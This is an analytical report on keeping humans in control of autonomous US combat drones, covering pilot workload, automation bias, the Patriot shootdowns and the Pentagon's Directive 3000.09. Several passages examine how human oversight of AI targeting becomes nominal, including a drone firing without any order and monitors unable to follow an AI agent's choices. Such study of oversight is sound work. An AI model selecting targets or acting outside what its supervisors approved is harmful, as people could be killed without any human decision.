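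The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares the risk of autonomous weapons with that of weapons that keep a human in the loop, counting both the probability of losing control and the consequences. Both matter because software could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause more harm. Suppose pilots mistake a friendly jet for an enemy once in 500 encounters and software does so once in 1,000. The pilots' errors would mostly be separate, but the software might repeat the same error in every drone that met the same conditions. A group of four drones with two missiles each could fire all eight before anyone reached them by radio.

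Human supervision doesn't eliminate such mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries with operators at their consoles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The machine's identification was wrong in both cases, so they show the danger of relying on it for quick decisions but give little reason to remove the operators.

Escalation is a greater concern before a war than during one. In a crisis, rival aircraft may fly close to each other, and either side may jam the other without meaning to start a fight. If a drone holds its fire when it loses contact, the likely result is a missed opportunity or a lost drone. But if it is allowed to attack whatever its software labels hostile, it could kill the pilot of a fighter that passes close by, without an order from either government. Leaders might then struggle to convince the other side that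 nobody had decided to shoot, and they might be unable to recall their other drones.

### Ways to keep the person involved

Better links would help, and a pilot's approval to fire takes little data to send. Live video might need 5 million bits per second, while an approval with a target number and an expiry time might fit into 100 bits. A transmitter that spends a full second sending those 100 bits can put 50,000 times as much energy into each bit as it could when sending video, which makes the approval much harder to jam. The evidence behind the decision needs more data, so a pilot might still be able to approve a target when he can no longer see a picture of it. As a compromise, the aircraft could send a short summary of the track with the reasons for calling it hostile.

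A signal also weakens with distance, so a fighter 10 km from the drone delivers one 100 times stronger than the same transmitter would at 100 km. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot acted as what Stassis called an airborne "quarterback" for an FQ-44. Such flights could lead to a link that is harder to jam than one from a distant ground station, but the fighter has to stay near the drone to keep that advantage, which exposes its pilot to more danger.

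A drone with a narrower task needs human decisions less often. A drone ordered to defend a patrol area, as in the Navy's December 2025 demonstration, could stay there after losing contact, follow intruders and report them when the link returned. Commanders could also keep drones out of dogfights and use them mainly at long range. Limiting a drone's shots would reduce the harm from a bad decision. For example, commanders could allow one missile per consent and none after a set number of minutes without contact.

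All of these reduce combat power. They would be least satisfactory in a large war with heavy jamming, where new enemy aircraft kept arriving and no friendly or civilian aircraft were nearby. An area consent with a short time limit would be most justified there, though someone would have to know that the area was clear.

Commanders have practical reasons to want a link even then. Without one, they can't send a drone to a more urgent target, tell it about a ceasefire, stop two drones from wasting missiles on the same aircraft, or find out whether an attack worked. Schwencke (2026) argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that the preference for keeping a human on the loop is "more than a normative one". Keeping a human on the loop is still a weaker safeguard than the Air Force's promise, because the drone would fire if the pilot was too busy to object.

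## Operator workload and the quality of approvals

Even when a drone must wait for consent to fire, a busy pilot may approve a shot without checking it properly. This is most likely when several drones need decisions at once.

In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming operators. Trevithick reports that this remark was general, but that Cropsey then turned to the Air Force's loyal wingmen, where he saw a risk of "drowning people in the data" once every sensor was connected. It is not clear how many drones the Air Force expects one pilot to direct, though past proposals have ranged from three to eight for each crewed fighter.

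Concern about operator workload predates the aircraft. In 2022 Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, wrote that designers had to plan from the start for how pilots and drones would work together, so that directing the drones did not overwhelm the pilots (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*).

Cropsey wants pilots to face "a relatively simple set of decisions", and he compared a good interface to a phone, which is easy to use despite its very complex electronics. The comparison works well for sending a drone to a patrol point, but it is less reassuring for weapons. A phone is simple partly because it hides how it reaches its results, and a person approving an attack needs to see some of that. Cropsey also wants faster decisions, which a simple screen can produce either by making the evidence easier to grasp or by leaving it out.

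### When requests arrive faster than answers

An invented example shows how quickly requests can pile up. Suppose each drone asks for a decision every 90 seconds on average, at random moments. A careful answer takes 20 seconds on average, but some take much less and others much more. One pilot answers the requests in order and does nothing else. The share of his time that they take up is:

load = number of drones × 20 / 90

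As long as the load is below 1, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from request to answer:

average time = 20 seconds / (1 − load)

The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a pilot who spends an average of only five seconds on each answer.

| Drones | Load, 20-second answers | Average time from request to answer | Load, 5-second answers | Average time from request to answer |
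|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 36 s | 0.11 | 5.6 s |
| 4 | 0.89 | 180 s | 0.22 | 6.4 s |
| 6 | 1.33 | Backlog keeps growing | 0.33 | 7.5 s |
| 8 | 1.78 | Backlog keeps growing | 0.44 | 9 s |

With four drones, the pilot is busy 89 per cent of the time and has few gaps in which to catch up, so the average time from request to answer is five times as long as with two drones. With six drones, four requests arrive every minute and the pilot can answer only three, so after ten minutes about ten are waiting.

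Such delays are long for air combat. Two jets flying head-on could close a 50 km gap in 94 seconds. About 7 per cent of the pilot's answers would take longer than that with two drones, and about 59 per cent would with four.

If the pilot answers in five seconds, there is no backlog, even with eight drones, but only because he checks less. The drones and their software are unchanged. Anyone judging him by his response times would wrongly conclude that he had improved.

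The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If every careful answer took exactly 20 seconds, the average time with four drones would be 100 seconds instead of 180. If instead each drone waited for an answer before sending its next request, and sent it 90 seconds later on average, the average time would be about 34 seconds. But real combat could make the queue longer, because several drones may detect the same enemy formation and all ask at once. The pilot also has to fly his own aircraft. If that takes half his attention, so that a careful answer needs 40 seconds, two drones load him as heavily as four do in the table.

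Operator workload gives commanders a reason to let each approval cover more, even when the radio link works perfectly, because doing so could shorten the queue of requests.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Experiments give no single limit on how many drones one person can supervise, partly because "supervising" can mean anything from studying a drone's video to glancing at its position on a map. Military drones once needed at least one operator each. *GURU* (2026) cites a DARPA programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

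In one experiment in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, eight experienced military drone operators watched for vehicles. One person with three drones and software aids missed 3 per cent of the vehicles' entrances and exits, while a team of three people with three drones missed 1 per cent. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 per cent of cases and took 13 minutes to stabilise the mission, compared with 8 per cent and three and a half minutes for the single operator. An air force might accept a few more misses to free two people for other work, but it should be more cautious if the operator also has to decide which vehicles to attack.

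Several studies find that the work gets harder somewhere between three drones and six. In 2004 Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre had 24 people at the US Air Force Academy monitor three and then five simulated drones, and they performed significantly worse with five. Ground operators in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found three drones fairly manageable and more than six challenging, mainly because the drones' tasks increasingly affected one another. Going from three drones to six raises the number of pairs that could get in each other's way from three to 15. Civilian results are a little more encouraging. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots successfully supervised four aircraft even in complex situations.

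With more automation, one person can supervise far more vehicles. The pilots in *FleetScape* (2026) used a mixed-reality display to oversee drones inspecting buildings. Each drone's output fell slightly when the fleet grew from five to ten, and fell further when it grew to 15. In a DARPA trial at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two experienced controllers took turns directing a swarm that at its largest included 110 drones, 30 ground vehicles and up to 50 virtual vehicles, IEEE Spectrum reports. *GURU* notes that one person could supervise 100 robots in field studies, but that measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

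None of those controllers was flying a fighter. Thirty-four military fighter aviators flew in close formation in an F-18 simulator under three conditions: with no other task, while operating a targeting pod, and while supervising drones. They had significantly more difficulty with the drones than with the pod, and both extra tasks worsened their formation flying.

Three drones per fighter therefore looks feasible, while eight would probably require the pilot to command them in groups. Grouping helped the ground operators in the one-to-many study, who could stay "on the loop" by managing teams instead of directing each aircraft. But they were managing only movement and sensors. A pilot can send four drones somewhere with one order and still need to make four separate judgements about what they may shoot.

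### Wrong advice accepted, good advice refused

Operators who have enough time may still approve carelessly, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. Researchers call this automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked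 at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

A little knowledge seems to make people most willing to defer. But these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of five aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than guessing, so deferring to a well-tested adviser would often have been sensible.

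Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, in the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group in 9 per cent. Counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

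The cadets refused correct recommendations in 44.4 per cent of the rounds in which the AI contradicted them, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. If pilots turned down sound proposals that often, their drones would miss many chances to fire, and commanders would have another argument for no longer requiring the pilots' approval.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. It is useful for officers to respond to evidence of testing, provided that their information about the software is up to date.

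Training may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also identified more of the practice aircraft correctly (77 per cent, against 52 per cent for the public), and they took the survey three years later. Skill at the task probably isn't the whole explanation, because the cadets still followed bad advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI.

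A bigger obstacle to applying these results to drones is that participants had to answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them harder to mislead and more stubborn. When a drone proposes a shot, the pilot sees its recommendation first and may have no opinion of his own to compare it with. The participants also judged one aircraft at a time, with no queue and no lives at stake.

More accurate software could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a drone's software is wrong once in 1,000 proposals and a pilot sees ten on each flight. The pilot would see a mistake about once every 100 flights, after hundreds of proposals that were right to approve.

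Operators can also cause deaths by rejecting correct advice from a system. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were trained soldiers in a war, so their experience covers some of what the surveys leave out. One of the jets, a British Tornado, was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery's equipment classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew therefore had reason to think they were the target. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, the battery fired under its self-defence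 rules.

False alarms were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered missile attacks. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot batteries might have expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the war, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If Patriot equipment had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82 per cent of its warnings would have been wrong. An operator who knew only that the equipment was 99.9 per cent accurate with friendly aircraft would have trusted each warning far too much.

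Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crews. Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. At his request, a team from the Army Research Laboratory spent much of 2004 reading documents, interviewing personnel and watching Patriot crews train. In a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

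In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases and puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. Brookings concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, although other systems might have prevented it.

These accounts are compatible. A crew can trust a display too much because designers gave them too little information to question it, or because their training taught them to leave the automation alone. Horowitz and Kahn mention an established practice of defaulting to automated settings. The operators might have saved the aircraft by questioning the identification, but they would have needed time, better information and training that encouraged them to do so, which an instruction to be more vigilant would not have provided.

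### When software chooses the evidence

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that even a careful person can give an empty approval if software has already chosen the evidence. She is concerned with data fusion, which combines radar tracks, video, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture. An agent built on a large language model could choose which sensor to use next, interpret conflicting reports and break a commander's goal into smaller ones. It could also change its approach based on its memory of earlier events.

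Davidovic's fairly modest standard is that human judgement must be part of the explanation for why a particular target was hit. She compares the person who approves an attack to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer has withheld the man's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charging papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake. In her view, final sign-off is "little more than window-dressing" when an agent like the officer has assembled the evidence.

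Davidovic rejects two common answers. The first is that people exercised their judgement when they developed and tested the agent. She thinks this is too remote from any particular attack, especially if the agent keeps revising its plans. The second is that someone could monitor the agent in real time. She replies that the agent would process too much for a person to follow, so the monitor would need another AI system to interpret it.

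Her case is conceptual and includes no experiment. She uses Anduril's Lattice as an example of a system that fuses battlefield data, but acknowledges that no public evidence shows it relies on language-model agents. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for developing such agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

The West Point experiment supports part of her argument. The researchers left the harder rounds out of their main error counts because those pictures completely hid one of the three identifying features, so participants couldn't check the advice and could only decide whether to trust the adviser. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture, and the cadets resisted most of the wrong recommendations.

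An approval can therefore still involve real judgement if the pilot has some evidence beyond what the software selected, such as a return on his own radar, a camera image or a report from another pilot. If the screen shows only a fused track and a label, and every other display draws on the same track, Davidovic's description fits well. Her argument is a good reason to give the approver an independent source of evidence, but it doesn't show that every approval after data fusion lacks real judgement.

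*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without describing what the human does or whether that makes any difference, much as greenwashing makes a product sound cleaner than it is. The paper cites a review of more than 100 studies, which found that combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations did especially badly in decision tasks and when the AI alone was better than the humans alone.

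That result is evidence against the assumption that adding a person always improves a decision. The comparison was with whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone, so it does not show that people made worse decisions with AI than without it. Accuracy is also only one reason to require approval. A pilot may be there to take responsibility for an attack or to notice that it would be unlawful.

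Wilson and colleagues also identify an incentive for nominal oversight. Some rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can avoid them by giving a person a minor role. The Pentagon's exemption of semi-autonomous weapons from senior review could create a similar incentive if officials count an operator's tap as selecting a target without asking what he knew.

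### Putting the decision with the commander

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues propose relying less on approval of individual actions. They argue that "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats have used, assumes that a person will micromanage a machine. They prefer mission command, a military practice in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, then lets subordinates decide how to carry out the task.

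This approach would greatly reduce the workload. In the queueing example, four drones would send about 80 requests in half an hour. A commander could instead make a few decisions beforehand about where the drones may go, when they may use force and when they must withdraw. Unlike a pilot with 20 seconds to decide, people would have time to discuss those decisions and consult lawyers.

The Patriot cases support the emphasis on command. People well above the console operators set the rules for self-defence, shaped the training and let automated operation become normal practice. Better decisions at that level might have saved both aircraft. But no commander could have known in advance that a particular Tornado returning home would look like a missile, so somebody had to notice the mistake at the time.

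Mission command also depends on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose well enough to recognise when an order no longer makes sense. A human pilot told to defend an area could work out that the order did not include shooting at an airliner that had strayed into it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Good command decisions can reduce the number of approvals a pilot must give and make each one easier. If they replace approvals altogether, the software selects the targets, however carefully the commander planned before take-off.

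### Better screens and better practice

Training can make quick approvals more accurate. Forty military aircrew flew a virtual-reality mission in which drones proposed targets for them to validate, then repeated the test 24 hours later. In between, one group spent 45 minutes practising this kind of judgement on a computer. The practice significantly reduced their error rates and response times.

If practice cut a careful answer from 20 seconds to ten, the average time with four drones in the queueing example would fall from 180 seconds to 18. The trained pilot would be faster because he had become better at recognising what matters, whereas the pilot who cuts his answers to five seconds does so by checking less. The experiment doesn't establish whether that skill would last for months or carry over to unfamiliar targets.

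Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people should treat opaque AI systems somewhat as handlers treat working dogs, relying on training and familiarity built over time because they cannot fully predict what the system will do. He also warns against treating trust as a single quality. For example, a system might reliably find enemy vehicles but never take account of the civilians beside them.

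The comparison to a dog handler suits a pilot who trains with the same software for years. It suits the Air Force's wingmen less well, because each quick software update could suddenly change how the aircraft behaves and make some of the pilot's experience out of date.

Screen design can also encourage checking. Kahn and colleagues cite research favouring designs that make people think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A drone's display could show the pilot the evidence and ask him to identify the object before revealing the software's identification, as the surveys did. It could also point out anything that conflicts with the proposed label, such as a track that follows an airline route. Both would take time, so they would be easier to use at long range or with fewer drones.

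Designers could also make unanswered requests expire and count as refusals. The backlog would stop growing, and the pilot would have less reason to approve old requests just to clear them. This would keep approvals meaningful, but the drones would lose some shots.

Researchers don't have to rely on pilots' opinions of their own performance to measure whether such changes work. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked pilots during an experiment where their drones were, and timed how long they took to look at the right place. The Air Force could test approvals just as directly by planting false proposals in exercises, such as one that labels an airliner as a bomber.

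The share of false proposals a pilot rejects is a better measure of whether he is making decisions than his response time, because one pilot may reject almost all of them in five seconds each while another takes much longer and approves them all. If pilots caught the false proposals when directing three drones but began to miss them with six, the Air Force would have a much better basis for choosing how many drones each fighter should direct.

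## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Air Force can decide how many drones a pilot directs and how the pilot approves their shots, but it must stay within a policy that covers the whole Department of Defense. Ashton Carter, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued that policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version dates from January 2023. The armed forces must follow the directive because their civilian superiors ordered them to, not because Congress enacted it, and those superiors can change it.

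### What every weapon has to satisfy

The central requirement in the Department of Defense's text is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this requirement by making judgment possible, even if people exercise little of it. The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment", so officials have to decide what the phrase means for each weapon.

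The surrounding clauses are more specific. A weapon must stay within the time and area its operator intended. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, and there must be procedures for switching functions on and off.

Relevant personnel must also be able to understand, audit and explain the weapon's technology and data sources. Whether they can do this for the loyal wingmen's mission software will depend on how much access the Air Force's licences give its testers.

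The directive requires realistic testing of every weapon it covers against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This requirement includes semi-autonomous weapons and programmes that use a fast purchasing route. After the first operational tests, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order more tests when the software changes.

Testers then look for new "operating states" and for changes in the "state transition matrix", which shows how a system can move between states. A simple drone might have three states: tracking a target, waiting for consent, and cleared to fire. If an update let it go straight from tracking to cleared, it would have no new states, but it could be cleared to fire without the pilot's consent. A change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system. The test director decides whether one is needed, so this safeguard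 depends on how closely the director's office examines each update.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming would also help anyone who wanted to relax a limit on the weapon.

The 2023 text of the directive has several clauses on testing AI in weapons, but it sets no pass marks. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

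Some evidence suggests that Pentagon teams do not follow all of the department's guidance on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's "responsible AI" tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment. The tenets are guidance from a 2021 memo, but they are based on ethical principles that the directive makes compulsory for weapons.

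Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are also too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were not weapons. The staffing shortage is more worrying, because the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

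### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though people often describe it in one of these ways. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification surveys, was the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy when the 2023 version came out. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

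The text supports him, because it contains a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, which would be pointless if the department had banned them. The closest it comes to a ban is a box in its flowchart marked "Do not develop or field the system", which applies only to a weapon that fails its review.

The directive encourages human target selection but does not require it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, can avoid senior review, and this gives programme managers a good reason to leave target selection to a person. The exemption is probably why some people believe the directive requires a human in the loop. If the reviews became quick or routine, the incentive would weaken, even if the directive's wording on human judgement stayed the same.

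### Two reviews and four exemptions

An autonomous weapon that qualifies for no exemption needs approval from three officials before formal development begins: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Before the armed forces can field the weapon, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and any of the three can stop it by refusing.

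The development review covers plans and design. The officials check, for instance, that the weapon's targeting method accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon is fielded, they need test evidence that trained operators can exercise judgement with the actual controls, a full legal review, and a system for monitoring the weapon in use.

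A lot of work can happen before either review. Formal development starts only after the preliminary design, and Horowitz stressed that the directive does not cover science and technology work. By his account, a laboratory could write and test target-selecting software before any reviewer had to approve it. Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. It includes prototypes that go into operational use, so a service can't avoid the fielding review by calling its purchase a prototype.

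Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only equipment as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that select only equipment as targets and defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels already deployed on operations.
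- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a device that stops an engine.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles might let a supervised wingman shoot back at a crewed fighter. The text does not define "defending" or require an attack to be under way.

The exemption, read narrowly, covers a drone that shoots down a missile coming towards it, but a broader reading could also include a drone that fires first at any fighter approaching another drone. The directive's wording does not settle which reading is right. The officials who wrote it may have been thinking mainly of missiles and small drones, but a military service could still argue for the broader reading.

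A wingman protecting the F-22 that directs it might also avoid senior review, because the exemption for crewed platforms includes "networked defense", where the weapon need not be on the aircraft it protects. Self-defence and escort are the most plausible first uses of autonomous fire by a wingman, and the directive could exempt both from that review. In these cases, the Air Force's promise that a person will decide every weapon release is stricter than the directive.

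### One drone, two trips through the flowchart

The directive's flowchart has four questions about a proposed weapon, and a "yes" to any of them exempts it from senior review. The table applies the questions to two versions of a hypothetical drone. In the first, the pilot approves each target. In the second, the pilot authorizes the drone to attack any aircraft its software labels hostile within a patrol area, and can call off an attack.

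| Question, in simpler words | Consent for each target | Permission to select targets |
|---|---|---|
| Has an earlier review covered it, or is it intended only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes, semi-autonomous only | No |
| Does it defend crewed platforms or bases against sudden or massed attacks, under supervision and against equipment only? | No need to ask | No, it attacks intruders anywhere in the area |
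| Does it defend uncrewed vehicles, under supervision and against equipment only? | No need to ask | No, its task is wider than that |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | No need to ask | No, it fires missiles |
| Result | No senior review | Senior review before development and before fielding |

The version that needs consent for each target goes through the ordinary process for buying weapons, and still needs testing, a legal review and trained operators. The Pentagon's purchasing guidance should also require officials to document why the weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Unless its loyal wingmen have been through that review, the Air Force should therefore have a document explaining why they don't need it. If the document were published, outsiders would learn more from it than from another assurance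 about human control, because it would have to describe the modes in which the Air Force intends the drones to operate.

The version that selects its own targets needs both sets of approvals, from four officials in all. They would have to be satisfied that the drone would stop when its permission expired or it reached the edge of the area, and that its design accounted for airliners and friendly jets crossing the area.

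The two versions could be the same aircraft with the same missiles. If the Air Force bought the first and later added the second as a software option, that would count as a modification of an existing weapon and would need both reviews. Commanders in the field could not authorise the change.

Later updates are harder to classify. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. For example, an update might lower the software's threshold for attacking an aircraft from 95 per cent confidence that it is hostile to 90 per cent. If those confidence levels are accurate, the chance of a mistake at the threshold doubles, from one in 20 to one in 10. Officials might disagree about whether that is a substantial difference or a routine adjustment. A Pentagon working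 group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if asked.

### The waiver for urgent need

Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, put a time limit on the waiver or require anyone to publish it. A provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress within 30 days, but the notification would not give Congress the power to block a waiver.

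A weapon with a waiver must still meet the requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review, because these appear in other parts of the directive. But the senior officials no longer have to check that it does, so the service that wants the weapon judges more of its own work.

In a war with heavy jamming, the Air Force might ask for area consent because pilots could not communicate with their drones. A waiver would help most, and could save months, if the service had already developed and tested the autonomous mode. New software would still have to meet the testing requirement, though officials under pressure might accept less evidence as "sufficient".

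### The update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order is in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum is addressed to the "Secretary of War" because the administration uses Department of War as a second name for the Department of Defense.

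The Pentagon did not publish a revised directive by the deadline. In late September, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), based on a Washington Post story, reported that the revision had not been released. News and web searches on 4 December 2026 found no reissued directive either. The Pentagon may have written a new version and kept it private. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues, which could contain instructions that outsiders never see.

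The president's order calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so an update could shorten reviews or allow more exemptions. It also calls for AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to respect the chain of command, so an update could instead make testing stricter.

The memorandum does not require a person to select targets. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A pilot who watched a drone choose its targets and could stop it would satisfy that definition, so the standard is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) wrote that the memorandum could be the start of a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. That is possible, but the memorandum is much clearer about speed than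 about who should choose targets.

The president also ordered a review of the directive every year. Horowitz had said in 2023 that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every 10 years, and that this had prompted the new version. Annual reviews suit software that changes every few months, but they also give officials ten times as many scheduled chances to loosen or tighten the rules.

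*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software behind an attack as a weapon system itself if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The directive currently covers only weapon systems, so it might not apply to a program that recommended targets from a headquarters, even if a pilot approved every recommendation without seeing the evidence. The CSIS proposal would bring the rules closer to the stage where Davidovic thinks much of the real decision is made.

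### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine is the official guidance on how the American armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026, replacing one from September 2024. The new edition is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. The public knows of it because Bloomberg News obtained a copy and reported on it in June. The only publicly available edition dates from 2018.

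A new chapter on the future of targeting foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring, and perhaps completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A person who only monitored the AI would be on the loop. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

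The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes only present practice, and the official did not define which decisions are critical. The claim about AI technologies also depends on a narrow meaning of the term, since the Phalanx gun already selects its own targets.

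The same day, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, made a broader promise that a planned network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". His wording echoes the directive's and is no more precise about who selects a target.

The doctrine cannot authorise a new weapon. The directive requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to publish joint doctrine consistent with it, so a drone that selected its own targets would still need senior review unless an exemption applied. Over time, though, doctrine affects which weapons the military requests, because officers train with it and use it to decide what equipment they need. If planners trained this way expect AI to initiate attacks, more of them will request weapons that can do so, and reviewers will face more applications.

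A Joint Staff spokesperson said that the revisions came from a process lasting several years and pointed to new material on reducing harm to civilians. The document is good evidence that senior officers consider less human control a realistic possibility, but it is not simply a plan to remove people from targeting. The surrounding text is hard to judge because the Pentagon chose not to publish the document.

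### Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one kind of task.

The command does not exist yet. Its planning team, Project Agincourt, aims to have it partly working by 1 October 2027 and to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says that for now the office behind the project can coordinate requirements, try out faster ways to buy equipment and recommend how to divide money. The military services keep control of most of the funding and purchasing.

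Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army, Navy and Air Force have over money and equipment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Congress must authorise the command before it can be set up. However, the law firm Greenberg Traurig points to an existing law that lets the president create a combatant command and notify Congress within 60 days. The firm's account of how the command can be created is more convincing because it identifies the statute, but the firm agrees that the budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation.

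Congress may not provide them soon. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support in the annual defence bill was doubtful. The fallback in the planning team's memo is for the Secretary to delegate powers he already has.

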